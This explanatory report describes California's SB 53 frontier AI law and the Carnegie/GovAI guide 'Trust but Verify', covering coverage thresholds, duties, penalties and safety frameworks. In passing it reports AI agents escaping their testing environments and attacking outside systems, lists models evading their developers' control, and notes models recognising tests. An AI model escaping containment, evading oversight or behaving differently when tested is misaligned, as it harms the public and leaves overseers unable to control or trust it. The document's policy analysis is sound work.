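# How California Is Implementing Its Frontier AI Law: The Carnegie and GovAI Report "Trust but Verify"

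## The report and the law it examines

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), regulates the companies that build the largest AI models. All of them must describe each new model when they release it and report the most serious accidents to the state. The largest of these companies must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, this made California the first US state to legislate specifically on advanced AI systems.

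The act is short, and much of its practical meaning depends on choices that state agencies and companies are still making. *Trust but Verify*, by Scott Singer, Jon Bateman and eleven colleagues, is a guide to those choices. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, published it on 10 November 2026. GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, also posted the report on its own site, noting that Carnegie had published it first.

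### Who wrote the report, and for whom

Singer, the lead author, works at Carnegie. Five of the report's twelve authors were at Carnegie when they worked on it. Kevin Wei and Sophie Williams are the GovAI authors, and the remaining five include researchers from Oxford and Berkeley.

The report has three parts. The first, Foregrounding, explains the reasoning behind the law, previews its requirements and draws general lessons. Readers who want only the broad picture can stop there. The other two parts, Foundations and Frontiers, cover the law's components chapter by chapter. The chapter introductions are for readers who want to know why a component matters and what the trade-offs are, while the chapters themselves are a reference for those who have to make the decisions. Singer and his co-authors warn that some questions will stay unresolved because the field moves so fast.

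Asterisks in the author list mark contributors who have since changed jobs. Michael Chen, who worked on the report while at Oxford, has joined the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the agency that receives companies' reports under SB 53. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has moved from Carnegie to Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of five outside advisers, has moved from the Foundation for American Innovation to OpenAI. Two more authors, Stephen Clare and Alasdair Phillips-Robins, are now at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving.

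According to the report, Chen, Cuéllar and Ball completed their work before they changed jobs, and nothing suggests that the new jobs shaped the conclusions. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have a direct interest in how strictly California interprets its law, so readers should know that people who helped interpret it now work for them. Chen's move matters because it makes the guide more likely to influence official practice than most think-tank papers are.

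It probably matters more that Cuéllar had earlier helped lead the expert group whose advice produced SB 53, and that Singer and Ian Klaus, another Carnegie author, had helped write that group's final report. *Trust but Verify* is therefore partly the work of people explaining how to carry out their own idea. That makes it a good source on what the law is for, but its claims about whether the approach works need checking against the statute and against events.

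### From a veto to a statute

SB 53 is California's second attempt at a frontier AI law. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047. According to CalMatters's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the bill would have required the largest developers to undergo outside safety audits and build a "kill switch" for emergencies, and would have made them more clearly liable for harm. It split Silicon Valley, and several of the largest developers fought it hard. The Legislature passed it, but Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the industry's objections.

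He then convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to a press release on the California Senate's website, its leaders were Cuéllar, then Carnegie's president; Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at Berkeley. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, came out on 17 June 2025. It set out principles under the motto "trust but verify", meaning that companies design and disclose their own safety practices and others check what they say. It did not endorse any particular bill.

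The reason to trust companies at all is that they hold much of the technical expertise. Singer and colleagues also argue for starting with trust because of what they call the evidence dilemma. Acting early may lock in bad rules, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. They think disclosure eases the dilemma because it produces the evidence that later rules will need. A later section considers whether it does so fast enough.

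Wiener's new bill turned the working group's principles into law. The California Legislature's own analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch". The bill dropped SB 1047's compulsory audits, kill switch and clearer liability for harm. It kept some lesser parts, including a plan for a public computing cluster and a weaker process for updating the definition of the models that the law covers. According to the Legislature's digest of the vetoed bill, a state agency would have updated that definition every year by regulation, subject to a board's approval. Under SB 53 an agency only recommends changes, and the Legislature must pass another bill to make them.

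The dropped provisions have since come back as proposals. In September 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had escaped their testing environments and attacked outside systems, Newsom asked state agencies how California might require outside evaluators and a kill switch. Their answer came on 18 November, eight days after the Carnegie report, and the Governor's office announced it in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The agencies recommend that the state set baseline safety standards, that companies undergo independent testing throughout training and deployment, and that the state have power to order a shutdown in an emergency. They also want authority to cap recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work. These are only recommendations, and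 the law in force is still SB 53, which requires much less.

### Whom the law covers and what counts as catastrophic

The duties in SB 53 depend on a few definitions, which appear in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a copy of the full text in an online archive of AI laws. The most basic is that of a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model, or "foundation model", trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. In the statute, a foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. The count of operations includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Computing power is an awkward proxy for danger, as the next section explains.

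A frontier developer is anyone who has trained a frontier model or begun to train one, so the law covers a company before its model is finished. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation counts as large. Most of the demanding obligations apply only to large frontier developers.

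Almost every obligation concerns catastrophic risk, and lawmakers drew that term tightly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model, including storing it or using it in-house, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of these things:

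- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

To count under the law, a harm must be both large enough and of a listed kind. A chemical or biological weapon that could hurt only ten people falls below the threshold, although CalMatters lists such weapons alongside the death toll as if either were enough. If a model gives a hospital wrong dosing advice and sixty patients die, the toll is high enough, but bad medical advice is not on the list. If criminals use a model to write malware, direct every step themselves and do $2 billion in damage, the case also seems to fall outside the law's definition, because the cyberattack clause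 covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight, unless the model also evaded its user's control. The criminals' close supervision would make no difference if they had instead asked the model for expert help with a nerve agent that could kill hundreds.

The definition explicitly excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from a model working together with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices, however large, does not count as property damage, so it cannot meet the $1 billion test on its own.

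### Duties and penalties

Several of the law's duties centre on three documents. The frontier AI framework is a public document in which a large frontier developer explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and the statute lists ten topics it must address. The transparency report accompanies the release of a new or substantially modified model. The internal-use summary, which a company sends to the state in confidence, covers risks from models it uses internally. The law also defines four kinds of critical safety incident, most of them involving actual death, injury or large-scale damage, which are described in a later section.

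| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | By when | Civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public, on the company's website | Since 1 January 2026; review at least yearly; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts (release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions) | All frontier developers | The public, on the company's website | Before or at the release of a new or substantially modified model | Up to $1 million for large developers; none for others |
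| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | The public, in the transparency report | Same as above | Up to $1 million |
| Send an internal-use summary | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | Up to $1 million |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | Up to $1 million for large developers; none for others |
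| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | Up to $1 million for large developers; none for others |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers | Everyone | At all times | Up to $1 million for large developers; none for others |
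| Make no such statement about following the framework | Large frontier developers | Everyone | At all times | Up to $1 million |
| Neither silence nor punish safety staff who report dangers or violations; inform them of their rights | All frontier developers | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | At all times; notice on permanent display or yearly in writing | None; employees can sue |
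| Run an anonymous internal channel for such reports | Large frontier developers | The same employees | Monthly updates to the person who reported | None; employees can sue |

Frontier developers with revenue under $500 million must publish transparency reports and report incidents, like larger ones, but as the last column shows, the statute sets no civil penalty if they do neither. A start-up with large investments and few sales could be in this position.

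A million-dollar penalty is modest for large developers. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and negligible for the leading ones. The amount depends on the severity of the violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. Lawmakers did not specify how to count violations, which could greatly affect the total penalty. It is unclear, for example, whether a framework that stays unpublished for six months is one violation or many.

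The act goes beyond disclosure because its penalties also apply to a company that breaks its own framework. The state can therefore enforce promises that were once voluntary, although companies still choose what to promise and can limit what is enforceable by making few commitments.

A false statement does not violate the law if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify what they removed, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

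An employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue, ask for a quick injunction and recover legal fees if they win. Once the employee shows that speaking up contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. These protections cover reports about risks from any foundation model a frontier developer works on, not only models above the 10^26 threshold that limits other parts of the law.

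### What each state body does

Cal OES, the state's disaster agency, has the largest role, and it handles AI through its cybersecurity centre. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and where the public can also report incidents. The agency must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. It can pass incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after weighing trade secrets and security. The public cannot obtain any of these filings under California's open-records law.

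The act does not give Cal OES power to inspect a company or demand documents from it. It expressly lets the agency write regulations only about federal rules. If the federal government adopts incident-reporting standards at least as strict as California's, Cal OES can designate them, and a company can then comply with SB 53's reporting rules by following the federal ones. Singer and colleagues describe an approach that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". As written, the statute mostly lets those bodies receive documents and sue over false ones.

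The Attorney General brings lawsuits under the law and is one of the officials to whom safety staff can report concerns with legal protection. The Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must consider comparable thresholds in federal law and international standards, and consult academics, industry and the open-source community. It must also consider whether a company could tell in advance that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the result.

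The remaining body that SB 53 provides for, a consortium of 14 unpaid members, may not exist. It would design CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster that would widen access to computing power and preferably sit within the University of California. But the provision takes effect only once the Legislature appropriates money for it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, states on an undated page that the Legislature has not yet done so and that the consortium cannot form without the money. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 4 Agenda* (2026) for 28 May is consistent with that account. It lists five items for the agency that would host the consortium, and CalCompute is not among them, but one agenda is weak evidence about a final budget.

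The first official reports under the act are due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's register of agency reports. They are Cal OES's report on critical safety incidents, the Department of Technology's recommendations and the Attorney General's report on whistleblower disclosures. All three are then due every year. The register also lists a one-off CalCompute framework with the same due date, but this will be hard to deliver if there is no consortium to write it.

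The reports on incidents and whistleblowers will probably contain little detail. The statute requires both agencies to anonymise and aggregate the information, and to leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. If only two or three companies have reported anything, the agencies may find it difficult to write anything useful without identifying one of them.

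### The choices the statute leaves open

Singer and colleagues expect California's first decisions to set how the state manages AI risk for years, and they note that New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. Their summary gives three examples of these decisions: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frontier AI frameworks should be, and how to sort urgent information about incidents from routine information.

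A different body makes each of these choices. Cal OES can decide on its own how to triage the reports in its portal. Each company initially decides how detailed its framework is. The state's only direct way to challenge that decision is a lawsuit in which the Attorney General argues that the document is too thin to comply. A court would then have to decide how much detail the law requires when it says a framework "describes how" the company approaches a topic. The Legislature decides coverage on the advice of the Department of Technology, whose first recommendations are due on 1 January 2027, the nearest deadline of the three.

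## Which companies and models the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company's obligations under the law depend on whether it develops such a model and whether its revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million, the threshold for a large developer.

Revenue is easier to check, since companies' accountants already do so, but it measures a company's size rather than danger, and it gives some odd results. Revenue from any business counts, not only sales of AI, so a carmaker that trained one frontier model for its own engineers would be a large frontier developer. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the laboratory, so a laboratory with a trillion-dollar company as a minority shareholder could still fall below the revenue threshold. The classification also lags behind revenue, so a company that earned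 $400 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until 1 January 2028.

The revenue test serves a stated purpose. In the findings at the start of AGORA's copy of the act, the Legislature says it wants to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

### Why lawmakers count operations

Lawmakers use the number of operations in a model's training to estimate what it can do because, for years, more computing power reliably produced more capable models. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that these gains were so consistent that they became known as scaling laws, and that each new GPT model before GPT-5 was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before.

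Computing power also has practical advantages as a threshold. A company has to reserve its chips in advance, so it knows before training starts roughly how many operations it will use, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. A single number leaves less to argue about than a set of tests. Large training runs are also expensive, so a small firm is unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

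Outsiders can sometimes estimate the number of operations used in training too. According to leaked data that Transformer cites, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10^14 operations a second, and a training run might achieve a third of that. Multiplying the number of chips by this reduced speed and the training time in seconds gives about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of California's threshold. The guess of one third could easily be off by a quarter in either direction, which wouldn't change GPT-4's status but could change that of a model close to the threshold.

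### A model close to the line

When researchers lack data on chips, they usually estimate training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token. About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) happen when the model makes a prediction, and about four more happen when the training software works out how to adjust the parameter.

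Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 4 percent below the threshold. If the developer then adds 5 percent more compute for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, the total rises to 1.008 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

A model's advertised size can overstate the computation needed to train it. Many current models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. A model with 2 trillion parameters that uses 200 billion at a time would need half as many operations as the one in the example to train on the same text.

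If the developer released the first version before doing the extra training, and had no other frontier model, it would not have to publish a transparency report for that version. It would have to publish one for the second version, even if the two were nearly identical. The developer's plans also matter, because the law defines a frontier developer to include a person who "intends to use" enough computing power. A company that had always planned the extra 5 percent would have been a frontier developer from the start of training.

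If a different company downloads the first version and does the extra training itself, the combined total is above 10^26, so the result seems to be a frontier model. But a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power, so on the most natural reading neither company qualifies. This protects researchers and small firms that adapt other people's models, but it also means that a frontier model could exist with no frontier developer responsible for it.

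Careful engineers could disagree about whether a model crosses the law's computing threshold, depending on which operations they count. Reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of trial answers, and it would be strange to leave that computing out. The statute is less clear about computing used for abandoned experiments or for a second model that generated some of the training text.

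### Frontier models that fall below it

The threshold already misses some of the models that lawmakers most wanted to cover. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that some of those models advanced the frontier. According to a LessWrong forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic's figures include reinforcement learning, so the company seems to count operations in much the same way as the statute.

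Anthropic has not said which of its models are above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on the LessWrong post, guesses that some Opus models are below it and the Mythos and Fable models could be above it.

If at least one Claude model is above SB 53's compute threshold, Anthropic is a large frontier developer, since its revenue is far more than $500 million. Its models below the threshold would still be exempt from most of the law's duties, which apply only to frontier models. The table shows how the law would apply to a capable model below the threshold at a company that also has one above it.

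| Duty | Models it covers | Effect for a capable model below the line |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Frontier models | The company may leave the model out |
| Transparency report | New or substantially modified frontier models | No report due |
| Internal-use summary | Frontier models | The company may leave the model out |
| Incident report to Cal OES | Frontier models | Voluntary, though the statute encourages it |
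| 24-hour disclosure of imminent danger | Frontier models | No duty under SB 53 |
| No false statements about catastrophic risk | Frontier models | No duty under SB 53, though other laws on deception may apply |
| No false statements about following the framework | Whatever the framework covers | Probably applies if the company chose to include the model |
| Whistleblower protection | Any foundation model | Applies |

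The last row differs because the act's whistleblower chapter is not limited to frontier models. The law would protect an Anthropic safety researcher who warned the Attorney General about catastrophic danger from a smaller Claude model, even though Anthropic would have no duty to report on that model. Employees of a company with no frontier model, finished or in training, would not have this protection, because the chapter binds only frontier developers.

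This is an interpretation of the text, and it does not imply that Anthropic or any other company has broken the law. If the interpretation is right, a company could legally skip these duties for such a model.

Anthropic appears to publish safety information about its smaller models even though the law doesn't require it to. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on a Chinese technology news site, takes misalignment scores from the safety documents that Anthropic publishes with its models. The scores range from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest of the four models listed, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, the largest, and a lower score is better. The smaller models did slightly worse on this measure, although Kaplan warns that models' growing ability to recognise tests complicates the comparison. The scores suggest that a model's size is a poor guide to how well it behaves, but they don't show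 that smaller models are more dangerous overall, because smaller models can do less damage if they misbehave.

A company that voluntarily includes its smaller models in its framework may also become legally bound to cover them. The state can enforce a company's framework, so the Attorney General could argue that a promise about every model is enforceable for every model. The company could reply that the statute defines a framework as a plan for catastrophic risk, and defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models. It is hard to say who would win, and that uncertainty would give a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against promising more than the law requires.

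According to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside regulation. SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident might have excluded it anyway.

### How better methods move the line

The statute's compute threshold is fixed, but developers can do more with the same number of operations as training becomes more efficient. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that AI training becomes about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 after two years. A developer could therefore match a model the law covers while staying far below the threshold.

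The sixfold figure is an average inferred from test results, and actual progress may be uneven. Still, the history of individual models is consistent with the overall trend. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Transformer reports that the research organisation Epoch AI estimates it used fewer than its predecessor. One reason was that researchers had found ways to get more performance from the same amount of computing power.

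Kaplan's comparison of older models shows how much can change after pretraining. He compared each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, with its score on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but IT之家 gives their capability scores as 127 and 142.5. A later model, o3, scored 149 with almost the same loss. GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Kaplan was arguing against using pretraining loss as a speed limit for the industry. The problem is smaller for SB 53 because the law also counts the computing used in reinforcement learning, but it gives every operation the same weight, however much capability it adds.

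The threshold is unlikely to become irrelevant, because the largest models may well stay above 10^26 operations for years. A shortage of chips was another reason for GPT-5's modest size, and researchers at Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. But as chips get cheaper, more companies will be able to train unremarkable models above the threshold, while the most efficient developers can build better ones below it.

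### Other ways to draw the line

The simplest change would be to lower the compute threshold. McCandlish said that Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers' models. He expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

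The main objection to a lower threshold is that it would cover companies nobody considers to be at the frontier. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, raised this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill by Anthropic that used the same 10^25 figure. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he wrote that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

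That worry would be reasonable if the compute threshold were the only filter, but SB 53 also has a revenue test. A start-up that came under the act at 10^25 would owe only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million. A better objection, at least in California, is that cutting the threshold to a tenth would make up for only about fifteen months of progress if efficiency rises sixfold a year.

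A capability test would directly measure what lawmakers care about. Kaplan prefers testing finished models to limiting pretraining loss, and he would also check whether a model can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He was discussing how companies should pace their own development, but lawmakers could use the same measurements to decide which models a law covers.

One difficulty with using a capability test is that SB 53 applies to a company from the moment it starts training a frontier model, before there is anything to test. The company would also usually run the test itself, and it could get a lower score by trying less hard to bring out what the model can do. One way around both problems would be to use a fairly low compute threshold to decide which models need testing, and the test results to decide which duties apply. That would be more accurate than the present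 rule but also more complicated, and the state would need someone competent to check the scores.

Dean Ball, an outside adviser on *Trust but Verify*, has argued for a different approach. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), he and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that the law select companies rather than individual models, for instance by how much they spend on AI research and development. The rules would then cover everything important inside such a company, including unreleased models and experiments that never become products, and the company could not avoid the rules by training a model more efficiently.

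This fits the facts about Anthropic well. If the concern is what a leading laboratory is doing, it makes little sense for coverage to depend on whether its latest model took 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 operations to train. The main objection is that a small company could build something dangerous on a small budget and escape regulation altogether. The Legislature anticipated a version of this problem, writing in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need further legislation.

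California could adopt part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea without rewriting the act. The whistleblower chapter already applies to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, and lawmakers could extend the framework and reporting duties in the same way. This would close the gap that Kaplan's disclosure revealed without covering any new companies. The change would create some unnecessary paperwork for small, harmless models, which lawmakers could reduce by exempting any model clearly weaker than the developer's best. It would fail, however, if a leading company trained all its models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

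### Who can change the definitions

Such questions belong in the Department of Technology's yearly review. The department must advise on whether the definition of a frontier model still "applies to foundation models at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and whether the two definitions of developers still fit their purpose. Kaplan's disclosure is strong evidence that the definition of a frontier model needs to change, since he describes models at the frontier that it leaves out.

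However, the statute's instructions for the review favour simple, predictable and verifiable definitions, which supports using computing power rather than a capability test. Research spending is more predictable than capability because a company can budget for it, but outsiders may struggle to check how a private company divides its costs. The department must also align its recommendation with any definition in federal law, as far as the act's purposes allow. If Congress adopted a threshold of 10^25, the department would have a good reason to recommend the same.

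To gather views, the California Department of Technology held information sessions and set up an online form with a field for each of the three definitions. It said it would review only input submitted through the form before 1 June 2026. Kaplan published his figures six months after that date, but the deadline need not stop the department from considering them, because the statute separately requires it to assess recent evidence.

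A more serious problem is that the form told people not to submit confidential or proprietary information, and warned that the department might publish responses with the senders' names. The department was asking for advice on a compute threshold, and the most useful evidence is how much computing power it took to train the leading models. Most laboratories treat that figure as a trade secret, so the form was poorly suited to collecting it.

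Nothing else in the act fills that gap. Transparency reports don't have to state a model's training compute, and the section on the review does not let the department demand it. In practice, each company determines for itself whether a model is above the threshold, and the public learns the answer only if the company discloses it. Requiring developers to disclose training compute, at least confidentially to the state, would be a modest amendment and would make any compute threshold easier to enforce.

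The department can recommend changes to the numbers in the law's definitions, but only the Legislature can make them. This keeps an agency from widening the law on its own, which matters because the definitions determine who can face penalties. It also makes updates slow. Legislators can introduce bills once they return to Sacramento on 7 December 2026, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An ordinary bill that passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

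The state's November recommendations give the Legislature another reason to look at the definitions. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes them as aimed at major developers of advanced models, a group that any bill would have to define. If legislators reused SB 53's definition of a frontier model for the proposed shutdown power, officials could not use that power against a dangerous model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover that model. But if Ho and colleagues are right about the pace of progress, by January 2028 a developer would need only 2.8 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the new threshold, to match a model that took 10^26 when SB 53 came into force.

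## How detailed a company's safety framework must be

SB 53 sets the topics that a frontier AI framework must cover, but the company decides what to promise about each one. In the summary of *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues ask how detailed these frameworks should be but do not answer. The statute's wording answers part of the question, and the law's first year offers some evidence on the rest.

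### Ten topics to describe

According to AGORA's copy of the act, a framework must describe how the company approaches each of these:

1. building national and international standards, and practices the industry agrees on, into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing whether a model has reached them;
3. reducing the risks that those assessments reveal;
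4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house;
5. using outsiders to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model is different enough to need a new transparency report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft or tampering;
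8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure that its own staff carry out these processes;
10. managing catastrophic risk from models it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight.

Requiring a company to describe its approach is much weaker than requiring it to meet a standard. A standard might require outside experts to test every model before release. Under SB 53, a company could arguably describe its approach by writing "we decide case by case whether to hire outside testers". It could then hire none all year without breaking its framework.

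The Attorney General would still have two arguments against a very thin document. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols". A protocol is a procedure that someone can follow, so a page of good intentions might not qualify. The Legislature also found that companies' voluntary reporting was not consistent or sufficient, and that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". Courts often use such findings to interpret unclear wording, although the findings themselves are not enforceable. The company would answer that legislators could have set standards but chose the word "describes" instead. The political history supports the company, since CalMatters calls the law a compromise, "a requirement for transparency rather than regulatory control".

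### Changing a framework or hiding parts of it

The yearly review of a framework need not lead to any change. A company can make a material change without anyone's approval, and the statute sets no standard for judging the justification it publishes. A company could apparently drop a safeguard because its competitors had dropped theirs, as long as it published that reason.

Companies also have 30 days to publish changes to their frameworks, and the statute does not say which version binds them in the meantime. Suppose a company removes a bioweapons test from its framework on 1 March, releases a model without running that test on 2 March, and publishes the new framework on 31 March. It seems to have met the deadline, but the published framework still required the test when the model was released, so the Attorney General could argue that leaving it online was a misleading statement about the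 company's compliance. Lawmakers could close this gap by making changes take effect only when they are published.

Redactions could matter more for frameworks than for other documents, because the most specific details are often the ones a company wants to hide. The act allows only redactions that are "necessary" to protect one of the interests it lists or to comply with another law. A company could reasonably redact the questions it uses to test a model's knowledge of nerve agents, since publishing them might help an attacker, but it would struggle to justify hiding which executive approves releases.

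The ban on materially false or misleading statements applies wherever a company makes them, including in interviews and blog posts. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, but this exception does not cover the duty to follow the framework. A company that honestly misreads its framework, fails to follow it, and then announces that it has complied might avoid a penalty for the announcement but still face one for the breach.

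### What the transparency report adds

A framework covers a company's models in general, while a transparency report covers one model at its release. The transparency report must include basic facts such as the release date and intended uses, as well as a way to contact the company and the types of output the model supports.

A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, the role of outside evaluators, and the other steps it took to follow its framework for that model. A company that used no outside evaluators can say so. The account of how it followed the framework is probably the most useful part for enforcement, because outsiders can compare it with the framework, and the company can face a penalty if the account is false.

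Companies may put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI laboratories commonly publish with a new model. These cards often contain a lot of other information. For example, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, explains how users can limit which websites the model visits and warns about leaked passwords and malicious instructions hidden in web pages.

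Whether a company must publish a report depends on who receives the model and why. A company that sells access to ten corporate customers must publish one, even if nobody else can use the model. But if a company lets ten outside laboratories try a model mainly to evaluate it, the law does not count that as a release.

### Why precise promises are riskier

Brookings describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into accountability that can be "evaluated, monitored, and enforced". That works only if the commitments are specific enough to check, and a company takes on more legal risk when it makes them so. Two invented clauses about biological weapons illustrate the problem. The vague one reads:

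> Before releasing a model, we assess whether it could meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon, and we apply safeguards as appropriate.

The specific one reads:

> Before releasing a model, we have two outside teams of biologists test it for at least 100 hours each. We release it only if its safeguards block at least 99 percent of our 5,000 harmful test requests.

| What happens before release | Breach of the vague clause? | Breach of the specific clause? |
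|---|---|---|
| The company does no biological testing | Yes | Yes |
| One outside team drops out, and the company goes ahead with the other | No | Yes |
| The safeguards block 97 percent of the requests, so 150 get through instead of the permitted 50 | Probably not | Yes |
| The company switches to a harder set of requests without updating its framework | No | Probably, though the public may be safer |
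| The safeguards pass at 99 percent, but staff know a simple trick that defeats them | Possibly, since the safeguards may not be "appropriate" | No |

In most of these cases, the specific clause is easier to enforce. The Attorney General could prove a breach from the company's own test records, whereas a court applying the vague clause would have to decide what was "appropriate". The exception is the trick that defeats the safeguards, because the company kept its precise promise without achieving the promise's purpose. The best clause for the public would require specific tests as a minimum and add a general duty to deal with any other danger the company knows about.

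A cautious company lawyer would still choose the vague clause. Publishing an inadequate framework can also bring a penalty, but inadequacy is harder to prove than a missed test. A campaign group or customer that spots a breach cannot sue and can only complain to the state or the press.

### How twelve frameworks scored

The frameworks that companies wrote before SB 53 took effect were mostly closer to the vague clause. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve AI companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They drew up 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for the scores.

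Under the benchmark, a company should state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. It should then set pairs of measurable thresholds, each consisting of a level of danger a model might reach and the strength of safeguards required at that level. If the company cannot make the safeguards that strong, it should stop developing or releasing the model until it can.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best practice among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median.

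| Area | Median score | Score if a company copied the best practice on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 20% | 75% |

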